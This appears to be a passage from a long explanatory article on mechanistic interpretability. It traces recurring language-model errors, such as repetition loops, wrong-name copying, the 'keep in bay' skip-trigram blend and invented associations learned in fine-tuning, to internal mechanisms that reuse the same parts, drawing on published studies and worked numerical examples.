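# Tracing language-model errors to shortcuts in their internal mechanisms

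## How a language model predicts the next word, and what counts as explaining an error

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. They write by predicting the next piece, adding one to the text, and predicting again. Some of their mistakes recur in similar forms across prompts and across models. One explanation is that training produces compact internal mechanisms that use the same parts for many cases, and that the recurring mistakes occur where this reuse goes wrong. Testing this explanation requires working out what the network's weights compute, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability.

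One such error is the repetition loop, in which a model's output settles into the same sequence over and over. In 2025, Google's chatbot Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing to fix a user's coding bug, PC Gamer reported. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested two small open models at default settings. On prompts calling for structured output such as JSON, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of generations and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%. On prose prompts, the figures were 0% and 7%.

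Copying the wrong name is a less noticeable error. After the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the next word should be Sara, but GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, gives Courtney a higher score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts of this kind, compared the model's scores for the two names, and found 884 errors.

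The third error is "keep in bay", a blend of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that a single component in a very small transformer cannot promote both real phrases without also promoting the blend.

### From tokens to a choice of word

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same name can be divided differently depending on where it appears. "Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph".

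Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and at every position in the text the model keeps a running total called the residual stream. The layers do nothing to this total except add to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, where *h* is the residual stream:

- *h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)
- *h″* = *h′* + feed-forward(*h′*)

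The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus what each component added, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed. Most of the methods below depend on this.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the current position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. "Promoting" a token means raising its logit.

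A procedure separate from the network then picks the token. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out that greedy decoding cannot leave a repetitive pattern once one has begun, because it keeps a single candidate text and never looks ahead. Chen and Wang give the exact condition: under greedy decoding, a position in a loop locks, meaning the repeating token is certain to be chosen, as soon as that token is even slightly more probable than its strongest rival. If that holds at every position on every later pass, the loop never ends. Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escape. The common compromise, top-p sampling, first discards the least probable tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it locks a position once the repeating token's probability reaches 0.9.

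Probabilities do climb that high. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeatedly fed a model the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", and the probabilities of the sentence's tokens rapidly saturated. Decoding rules explain why a model then stays in a loop, but the network itself produces the rise in probability.

### Where a head looks and what it does there

Information moves from one token to another through attention layers, each of which consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including the current one. Each comparison produces a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the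 result by an output matrix and adds it to the current position's residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that this computation has two separable parts. The query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. The value and output weights (the OV circuit) determine how an attended token affects the output. Suppose "Ralph" appeared earlier in the middle of a sentence, and the current token is "R" at the start of a new paragraph. One head's QK circuit gives the earlier "Ralph" a high attention weight, and its OV circuit then raises the logit of "alph".

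The OV circuit gets no information about the "R", so any other token that attended equally strongly to "Ralph" would receive the same push towards "alph". This is why the model can produce the error "keep in bay". Both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", which promotes both "mind" and "bay".

Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix to make it larger, apply a simple nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix to return it to its original size. They are much harder to interpret than attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of their small models. Yet they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an explanation of an error in a full-sized model that mentions only attention heads may be correct, but it leaves out most of the model.

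### An induction head on A B C A B

Heads in different layers can combine. The best-understood combination is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. For example, in the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, the induction head finds the earlier B and promotes C as the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one step back from every position and writes down what it finds there. The vector at C now carries the information "preceded by B".
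2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches positions preceded by B. The key at C fits, so the head attends to C.
3. The head's OV circuit copies: it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, here C.

This procedure does not depend on what A, B and C mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding their model random tokens repeated three times, text unlike anything in training, and the heads still attended where the theory predicted. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token in the text and does nothing. The details are more complicated in larger models, but according to Barez and colleagues the principle still holds.

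Induction heads predict that what followed a word last time will follow it again. This is often right in ordinary prose, where names and phrases recur. In a repetition loop, each pass adds another match, so the prediction seems better supported. This makes induction heads an obvious candidate for the cause of such loops, though their role has yet to be established.

### Why training keeps rules that sometimes fail

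Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, where the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rule might raise the right token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 in 95 cases out of 100 and cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 in the other five. This would lower the total loss by 95 × ln 3, about 104, in the first group and raise it by 5 × ln 4, about 7, in the second. Training will keep such a rule unless it finds one that lowers the average loss further. Elhage and colleagues make the same guess about "keep in bay", calling it "likely a good trade for the model on balance", although they did not measure how much such errors add to the loss.

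Training is even less likely to remove a wrong rule that causes no errors on the training text. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In every training example, counting the brackets and checking that they nest properly gave the same answer. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings where the two rules agree. On strings where the rules disagree, such as one with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that don't nest properly, some models' answers matched the counting rule, others matched the nesting rule, and a few depended only on the first symbol. If the task is to check nesting, counting is a shortcut, because it gives the right answer on the training data without computing what the task requires.

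A model's limited size also pushes it to generalise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and estimated that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower figure for its own transformers, about 0.8 bits per parameter, but also finds that capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 5.4 billion bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, so a table with just one bit for each would be more than 20,000 times too large for the model to store. Most of those sequences never occur, so the table could be smaller, but real text also has patterns far longer than three tokens. When Morris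 and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise.

A language model is therefore under pressure to share parts between cases. This is a reason to expect errors from sharing, but researchers have to intervene on the model to get evidence that sharing caused a given error.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral or unrelated value to see what depends on it. Zeros are the easiest choice, but the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros, and the damage may come from that unusual input. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these substitutions remove only the information that varies between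 the prompts and keep what the prompts share.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark it is. The test does not detect components that represent that the text is English or that the answer should be a place, because both prompts share those features.

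Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. These tests can give opposite answers. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back, but breaking one changes nothing. In the name-copying task, for example, backup heads take over part of the work after researchers ablate a head that copies the right name. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same split between sufficiency and necessity mathematically and traces it to redundancy. An ablation that does no harm is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Any result, positive or negative, holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

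### Describing, reproducing and predicting an error

People use "explain" for achievements of very different difficulty.

The easiest way to account for an error is to describe it after the fact. Google's Logan Kilpatrick called Gemini's loop an "annoying infinite looping bug", which is accurate but doesn't identify the cause. A far more technical statement can also be only a description. For example, "the head attended to Courtney" describes one event inside GPT-2 small on one prompt, and someone could have told an equally good story if the head had attended elsewhere. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretability claim remains descriptive unless it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

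A stricter test is whether a proposed mechanism reproduces the error. The mechanism is usually a circuit, a subset of the model's components. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and run what remains on prompts that the full model got wrong. The circuit passes if it gives the same wrong answer. If it outputs Sara where the model outputs Courtney, it may still explain how the model gets names right, but it omits whatever caused this error. Zhang and colleagues treat reproduction as necessary but not sufficient, which is sensible because adding a constant bonus to the repeated name's logit also reproduces some of the errors without explaining any of them.

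Prediction means saying in advance which untried inputs will fail, and how. Li and colleagues distinguish this from predicting the effect of an intervention, which interpretability researchers test more often. In their bracket models, certain heads had attention patterns that tracked the nesting, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unseen strings. Ablation then showed that some of those heads worked against the rule, so the attention pattern predicted the models' behavior well but would have been a poor causal explanation of it.

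### What behavioural testing already gives

Behavioural testing finds or predicts errors from inputs and outputs alone. It needs only runs of the model and something to compare the outputs with, so it is fast, takes little compute, and scales. However, a correct answer does not show which rule produced it. The counting and nesting models look identical until somebody tries a string on which the two rules give different answers. Barez and colleagues emphasise this weakness, but they also complain that gains are claimed for many interpretability methods without a proper comparison against simple baselines, including behavioural ones.

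A fair comparison tests mechanistic and behavioural predictions on the same new inputs, and lets the behavioural predictions use everything observable from outside the model. For repetition loops, anyone who has run Qwen3-4B on a few hundred prompts knows that structured output is risky and prose is not. A theory of attention heads that only makes the same forecast adds no predictive power. To do better, the theory must predict which structured prompts will cause loops, or identify prose prompts that do.

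Errors in copying names are so rare that accuracy is a poor measure of how well we can predict them. Always predicting that the model will be right is correct on more than 99% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated, but it identifies no errors. A better measure is the AUC-ROC, which is how often a predictor ranks a random correct case above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predictors can use output probabilities here too. A narrow gap between the probabilities of Sara and Courtney is a plausible warning sign, and we can measure it without examining the model's internals.

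Knowing the mechanism could also reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues found the error "keep in bay" by reading a model's weights, and someone testing only the model's outputs would have had little reason to try it.

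## Errors read directly from the weights of one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found the "keep in bay" error in a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, which is simple enough to write out as a sum. They multiplied its weight matrices together until every remaining number linked one token to another, then searched the largest numbers for patterns. In a model this small, researchers can prove that sharing parts produces the unwanted phrase. It is harder to say how much the error matters, or whether larger models make it too.

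### Multiplying out the weights

A transformer with no layers has two matrices, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors into logits. Their product is a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

An attention layer adds one term for each head. Call the current token *b*, a token that the head can attend to *a*, and a candidate for the next token *c*. Leaving out position and some rescaling, the logit of *c* is

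logit(*c*) = *D*(*b*, *c*) + the sum, over all heads and all tokens *a* in the text so far, of *A*(*b*, *a*) × *V*(*a*, *c*)

- *D*(*b*, *c*) is the direct path from the current token to the next, as in the model with no layers.
- *A*(*b*, *a*) is the attention weight that the head's QK circuit gives to *a* when the current token is *b*.
- *V*(*a*, *c*) is the amount that the head's OV circuit adds to the logit of *c* when *a* gets all the attention.

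Each term in the sum is a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token *a* and the current token *b* together change the score of a third token *c*. In one of the models, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", which continues the spelling of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

The formula also shows why researchers can study the two circuits separately. If they run the model once to record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens.

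Reading the weights is difficult because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and 12 heads with two matrices each have 60 billion. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody could keep all of it in mind. A single entry can also be misleading, since one head may have a weight of zero for a useful skip-trigram only because another head already implements it.

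### Why most heads copy

Most of the largest entries that Elhage and colleagues found were for copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" appeared earlier and the current token opens a LaTeX command, a head promotes "lambda" again. This crudely adapts the model's predictions to the text, since a word used once is likely to come up again.

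The researchers used eigenvalues to count the copying heads. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of an expanded OV matrix means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a large surplus of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying significantly, which agreed with what the researchers found by reading the entries directly.

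The measure is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits on average. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a more intuitive reason to trust the measure in small models. A copying head turns "this token is X" into "say X", so its matrix should be roughly diagonal, with positive diagonal entries.

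A head that only copied would never produce a blend like "keep in bay", because each earlier token would promote only itself. Blends need a source token that promotes at least two different outputs, each suited to a different current token. For example, if one head both repeated " Ralph" after "Mr" and supplied "alph" after "R", it would also promote "alph" after "Mr". Elhage and colleagues sometimes saw heads that partly specialise in words split into two tokens, and this specialisation would reduce such errors.

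### Four phrases from one head

For a single head, Elhage and colleagues write the effect of a skip-trigram as the product *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *f*₁(*a*, *b*) × *f*₂(*a*, *c*), where *a* is an earlier word, *b* is the current word and *c* is the next word. The attention weight is *f*₁ and the OV effect is *f*₂. Neither factor contains both *b* and *c*, so the head can't take into account whether the next word suits the current one.

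Suppose that "keep" appears earlier in the text. The head gives it an attention weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at". The OV effect of "keep" is 3 on both "mind" and "bay". The head then changes the logits as follows:

| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| "at" | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

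Adding 1.8 to a word's logit multiplies its odds relative to any unaffected word by about 6, and adding 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. The incorrect phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" get this boost along with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

Choosing different numbers doesn't help. The table is a column of attention weights multiplied by a row of OV effects, so one row is always a multiple of the other. This means the table has rank one and its two diagonals have equal products, here both 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7. The ideal table would have 1.8 for "in mind", 1.5 for "at bay" and zeros for the two blends. Its diagonals have products of 2.7 and 0, so it has rank two and one head cannot produce it.

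Changing the OV effects to 4 on "mind" and 2 on "bay" means the head boosts "mind" more than "bay" after both "in" and "at". This pushes the model towards "keep at mind" over the real phrase "keep at bay".

The head raises "mind" and "bay" equally above the rest of the vocabulary, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The direct path *D*(*b*, *c*) can, by favouring "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". It could also cancel the unwanted boost to "bay" after "in" by subtracting 1.8 from its logit. But the direct path doesn't depend on earlier words, so the subtraction would apply after every other source word too. In a text about a van parked in bay 12, the odds of "bay" after "in" would needlessly fall by a factor of six.

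A second head can fix the problem properly. One head attends to "keep" only from "in", with weight 0.6, and promotes only "mind". The other attends to "keep" only from "at", with weight 0.5, and promotes only "bay". Together they produce very nearly the ideal table, with a small error because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. But the same 12 heads must also handle every other source word that belongs to several phrases.

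Another solution is to change the architecture. In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) prove that a simplified attention layer without softmax can represent any sum of pairwise effects, where the strength of one token's effect on another depends on both tokens. This layer is not enough for effects that depend on three tokens at once, so they propose a form of attention that scores tokens in threes and gives each pair of attended tokens its own value. They use the skip-trigram bug as one illustration of what it can represent. The pair "keep" and "in" could promote "mind" while "keep" and "at" promoted "bay". The new layer requires much more computation. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary attention compares on the order of a million pairs, while the basic version of the new layer handles on the order of a billion triples.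 They suggest approximations to reduce this.

### Tokens compete for attention

The model's weights determine only a score for "in" attending to "keep", not the attention weight of 0.6 assumed in the example. Softmax computes the attention weight from this score and the scores for every other token in the text so far. If "keep" contributes 6 to the softmax total and the other tokens contribute 4, its attention weight is 6/10, or 0.6. Adding another token that contributes 10 reduces this weight to 6/20, or 0.3, and the boost to "bay" drops from 1.8 to 0.9.

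A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, argued that this competition undermines the idea of reading a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams. The argument is based on a small task in which the model must predict the last letter of a string from the first three, and the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT.

No sum of skip-trigrams can do this. The current token is always Q, so the model's score for T minus its score for F must be a constant, plus an amount for A or B, plus an amount for C or D. T is right for ACQ and BDQ, so the differences for those two must add up to a positive number, while F is right for ADQ and BCQ, so the differences for those must add up to a negative number. But both totals contain the same amounts, so they must be equal.

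Yet a single attention layer with two heads can solve the task, because each head can use one letter to switch off its response to another:

- The first head gives B a very high score, C and D a medium score, and A and Q a low one. It promotes T when it attends to C and F when it attends to D, and adds nothing when it attends to B. It therefore answers correctly for strings that start with A and stays silent for the rest.
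- The second head does the reverse. Its highest score goes to A, which has no effect on the output, and it promotes F for C and T for D.

The switch can be sharp. For example, the first head's scores might be 10 for B, 5 for C and D, and 0 for A and Q, and C's OV effect on T might be 3. On ACQ, C then gets 98.7% of the attention and adds 2.96 to the logit of T. On BCQ, C gets only 0.7% and adds 0.02, although the entries in the weights for the skip-trigram "C … Q T" are the same in both cases.

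The critic also gave a hypothetical example of how this could happen in a real language model. A head might suggest nouns related to those in a news article, but attend strongly to Python keywords whenever they appear and then add nothing to the output. Someone reading its skip-trigrams would wrongly expect it to suggest news vocabulary in the middle of a program. More generally, reading the entry for one pair of tokens doesn't tell you what the head will do in a text that contains other tokens.

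Elhage and colleagues had noted the role of softmax in a footnote and mentioned a related problem with ranking skip-trigrams by size. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a given current token leaves its attention weights unchanged. Raw scores for "in" and "at" are therefore not comparable, and a list of a head's largest skip-trigrams depends partly on how the researcher normalises the scores.

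The "keep in bay" example still holds despite the objection, because other tokens that reduce the attention "keep" receives shrink its effects on "mind" and "bay" by the same proportion. Within any one text, the table of that head's contributions from "keep" therefore still has rank one. The weights alone don't show how large the unwanted boost will be in the texts the model processes, or whether something else in those texts will offset it.

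### What makes a skip-trigram a bug

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied to the critic, accepting the example and calling it clarifying. He wrote that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He still thought skip-trigrams were the right units. He explained that "independent" in the paper referred to the heads, each of which implements its own skip-trigram model, and not to the skip-trigrams within a head.

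Olah compared attention to the way proteins bind to one another. Each pair of proteins has a binding affinity, a measure of how readily the two attach. A protein with a much higher affinity can block another from binding, so the affinity of one pair isn't enough to predict what will happen in a mixture. Biologists still use binding affinity, but they look up the affinities of everything present to work out which proteins will bind.

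He then distinguished two ways of describing such a system. A "global story" lists all the affinities and the rule by which they compete. An "on distribution story" lists only which proteins block which others in practice. The second is shorter and highlights what usually matters, but may fail in unusual conditions. Olah prefers the global kind for neural networks because he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have tested. He had once studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and saw clear patterns. When he went back to ordinary training text, he found that the components he thought he understood also did other things, often as their main function.

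On this view, you can work out from the weights and the softmax rule what a one-layer model will promote in any given text. That answers part of the objection, but Olah conceded another part, that the researchers had to use their own judgement to call some skip-trigrams correct and others bugs. An impartial account of the mechanism would list both "keep … in mind" and "keep … in bay" as skip-trigrams that the model implements. The second is a bug only relative to a distribution of text or a task.

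*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) examines how a single attention layer stores facts, each consisting of a subject, a predicate and an object. If five subjects each have their own predicate and the object is always the same, a table that marks those five subject-predicate pairs as true and every other pair as false has rank five. A model that gives the same object for every input needs only rank one, and it passes any test that uses only the five real pairs. It would also answer nonsensical questions, such as where Malaysia was born. Wong points out that researchers rarely check such inputs because there are too many of them.

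One of Wong's examples shows how a head can get by with simple addition. It stores where three people were born and where they live, choosing between Singapore and Malaysia. The head divides its attention equally between the person and the predicate, which each push towards one country:

- Bernard adds 2 to Singapore's lead over Malaysia, Colin subtracts 2, and Astrid adds nothing.
- "Born in" adds 1 to Singapore's lead, and "lives in" subtracts 1.

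The head gets all six facts right. Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, Colin was born in Malaysia and lives there, and Astrid, who has no effect of her own, was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. But the head could not get both facts right for someone who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore unless the attention weights or the effects of the predicates changed. That person's effect would have to be below −1 to get the birthplace right and above 1 to get the home right. Whether the head makes errors therefore depends on who is in the data.

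### Skip-trigrams spread over several heads

Two heads can handle "keep", but a model may have more phrases of this kind than heads. Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan studied this case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. As with "keep", several current tokens attended to the same source, and the right output depended on the current token. When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Part of a skip-trigram looks misleading on its own, so the researchers advised caution about studying heads in isolation.

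At first they did not know how the trained models did it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm in a simpler model with two heads. In terms of the "keep" example, it works like this:

1. One head attends from the current token to itself. After "in" it promotes "mind", and after "at" it promotes "bay", whatever came earlier.
2. The other head attends to "keep" if "keep" is in the text, and then adds nothing.
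3. If "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token instead and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

The two heads cancel unless "keep" is in the text, in which case the right word gets its boost. "Keep" works by drawing the second head's attention away from the current token, so the method depends on the competition for attention that the critic had pointed out. Two heads are enough to handle many skip-trigrams that share a source, with no unwanted blends.

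This weakens the argument that blends are unavoidable. A sum of fixed skip-trigrams needs more heads as the number of independent phrases grows, but a real attention layer can sometimes use competition to avoid that limit. The toy task was easier than ordinary text, though, because all its skip-trigrams started from the same token, while ordinary text has thousands of source words with phrases of their own. The trained models were also less tidy than the algorithm, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams. After finding this solution, the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition", the usual name for storing more features than a model has separate components, was the right description.

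Someone tracing an error may find that one head's weights boost "keep in bay" even though another head removes that boost. In a one-layer model, they can check for this by adding up the contributions of all the heads and the direct path. Larger models require a method for separating what the heads do jointly.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new attention layer, with many more heads than the original, to imitate a layer of an existing model. They added a penalty that favours simple heads. For each head, the penalty is the product of the nuclear norms of the QK and OV matrices, raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with both the size of its entries and the number of independent parts in it.

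An example with a power of 0.75 shows why the power has to lie in that range. Suppose that each independent part adds 1 to a norm. If two unrelated skip-trigrams share one head, both norms are 2 and the penalty is (2 × 2)^0.75, or about 2.8. With separate rank-one heads, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, so training favours the split. An induction head is different because every part of its QK circuit works with every part of its OV circuit. With two parts in each circuit, the penalty for one head is again about 2.8, but reproducing all the combinations would take four rank-one heads with a total penalty of 4, so training favours keeping the induction head whole.

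This would make a model's errors easier to read without removing them. The head that produces "keep in bay" already has rank one in both its circuits for "keep", so splitting it would not reduce the penalty, and the new layer is trained to reproduce the old layer's outputs, including its mistakes. In practice, Jermyn and colleagues did find heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They thought the training setup was probably at fault and moved on to simpler experiments.

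One of those experiments gives evidence that sharing between heads is common in a larger model. Researchers trained a network to imitate single layers of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features, each of which could draw on a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers considered this moderate evidence of such sharing. In a separate test, a method that covered the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as one that treated each layer separately, which suggests that some features are also shared across layers.

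### What the bugs cost, and whether larger models have them

Elhage and colleagues left open how much the bugs add to a model's loss and whether the bugs persist in larger models, where they expected other effects to hide them partly but not completely. They reported that bugs were very common in the expanded weights, though they said they had printed slightly more interesting examples than average. They did not report how often the bugs changed the word a model would output.

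A single bug may add very little to a model's loss. Suppose that, before the head from the worked example acts on "keep … in", the model gives "mind" a probability of 10% and "bay" 0.1%. The head adds 1.8 to both logits, which raises "mind" to about 40% and "bay" to 0.4%. If the next word is "mind", the loss on it falls by about 1.39. If the head had promoted only "mind", the loss would have fallen by just another 0.003. Greedy decoding would choose "mind" in either case, so nobody reading the output would notice the bug. The bug does more harm where "bay" is wrong but was already fairly likely, because multiplying the odds of a likely word by six can put it first. These numbers are illustrative, and the total harm in a real model depends on how often such cases occur in its text.

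Larger models have more ways to correct the problem. Once an attention head has moved information about "keep" to the position of "in", the feed-forward layer receives information about both words in one vector and can respond to the combination by promoting "mind" but not "bay". Whether a model learns to do this for a given phrase depends on how much it reduces the loss, and a reduction of 0.003 on a rare phrase has little effect on training.

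Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for skip-trigram-like rules in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, to find features in each attention head's output. For each of these output features, they then looked for pairs of features, one from an earlier token and one from the current token, that would activate it. In the first layer, for example, one feature activates on "then" when "If" appeared earlier. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, although the descriptions were worse in later layers.

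Competition for attention also mattered here. One feature in the first layer activates at the end of web addresses, when "://" is followed by "com". If "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues estimate that anywhere from over a quarter to a majority of features have a potential distractor of this kind. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and on average these activated the feature less strongly. To check that the distractor was responsible, they inserted one to four copies of it at the start of real examples, and the feature's activation weakened further with each copy. This confirms in a trained language model that a list of skip-trigrams leaves out part of what a head does, as the critic had shown with four strings.

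The study shows that rules of this kind exist in a larger model, but doesn't measure how many of them are bugs. It tested the rules on the examples that activated a feature most strongly and on random examples that didn't activate it. Blends such as "keep in bay" are rare in natural text, so these examples would seldom include them. To measure such errors, researchers would need to start from pairs of real phrases that share a source word, construct the blends, and check how much the source word raises the logit of the wrong ending.

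## Training experiments in which one mechanism both generalises and errs

Skip-trigram bugs come from a limit on what one attention head can represent. Other errors occur in models with enough capacity to avoid them, because training favoured weights that extend a pattern beyond the data. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces both correct and false inferences to this kind of preference.

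The researchers taught models facts about invented people. Suppose the training text states that Marie and Raul both live in Paris and that Marie speaks French. A model that completes "Raul speaks" with "French" has generalised, since people who live in Paris usually speak French. If the text instead states that Marie codes in Java, a model may complete "Raul codes in" with "Java". This is the same inference, but living in Paris has no bearing on which programming language someone uses, so the researchers count it as a hallucination.

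### Real and invented associations in five open models

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them further on a small amount of new text about 100 people with invented names. The people were in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a first fact, such as a home city, and a second fact, such as a language. The text gave the first fact for all 100 people but the second for only 20, four in each group. The researchers then tested whether the models would fill in the second fact for the other 80.

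One association, between cities and their languages, was real. The researchers invented the other four, which linked cities to the wrong languages, countries of birth to programming languages, professions to disliked colours, and sports to kinds of music. For each question, they ranked ten candidate answers by probability and recorded the rank of the expected answer, counting the top as 0. The table gives the average ranks over three runs.

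| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The ten candidates were the five first facts and the five second facts. A random ranking would average 4.5, and a model that had learned only to answer colour questions with a colour would average 2. Compared with these baselines, every model filled in the real languages almost perfectly. Half of the 20 scores for invented associations are below 1, so four examples per group were often enough to teach a false link. But three scores are above 2, and Qwen-2-7B shows no sign of having learned two of the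 associations.

For every model and association, the researchers tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and reported results for the one with the best test score. The table therefore shows how readily the models make these inferences under favourable settings, and ordinary fine-tuning might produce fewer.

A second experiment used 500 real people from a question-answering dataset and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. This time the text gave the sport for half of the people. The average positions ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. The result for Llama-3-8B was very unstable, with an average of 2.29 and a standard error of 4.26.

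The training text alone doesn't determine whether "Raul codes in Java" is a mistake. In that text, everyone in Raul's group whose programming language is given uses Java, just as everyone whose spoken language is given speaks French. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the world. Olah conceded something similar about skip-trigram bugs.

### Two models with the same expressive power

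To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained a much simpler model, with one attention layer and one head, on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four. The training data gave the second fact for only one person in each group, so the model had 100 statements to learn and 60 to fill in.

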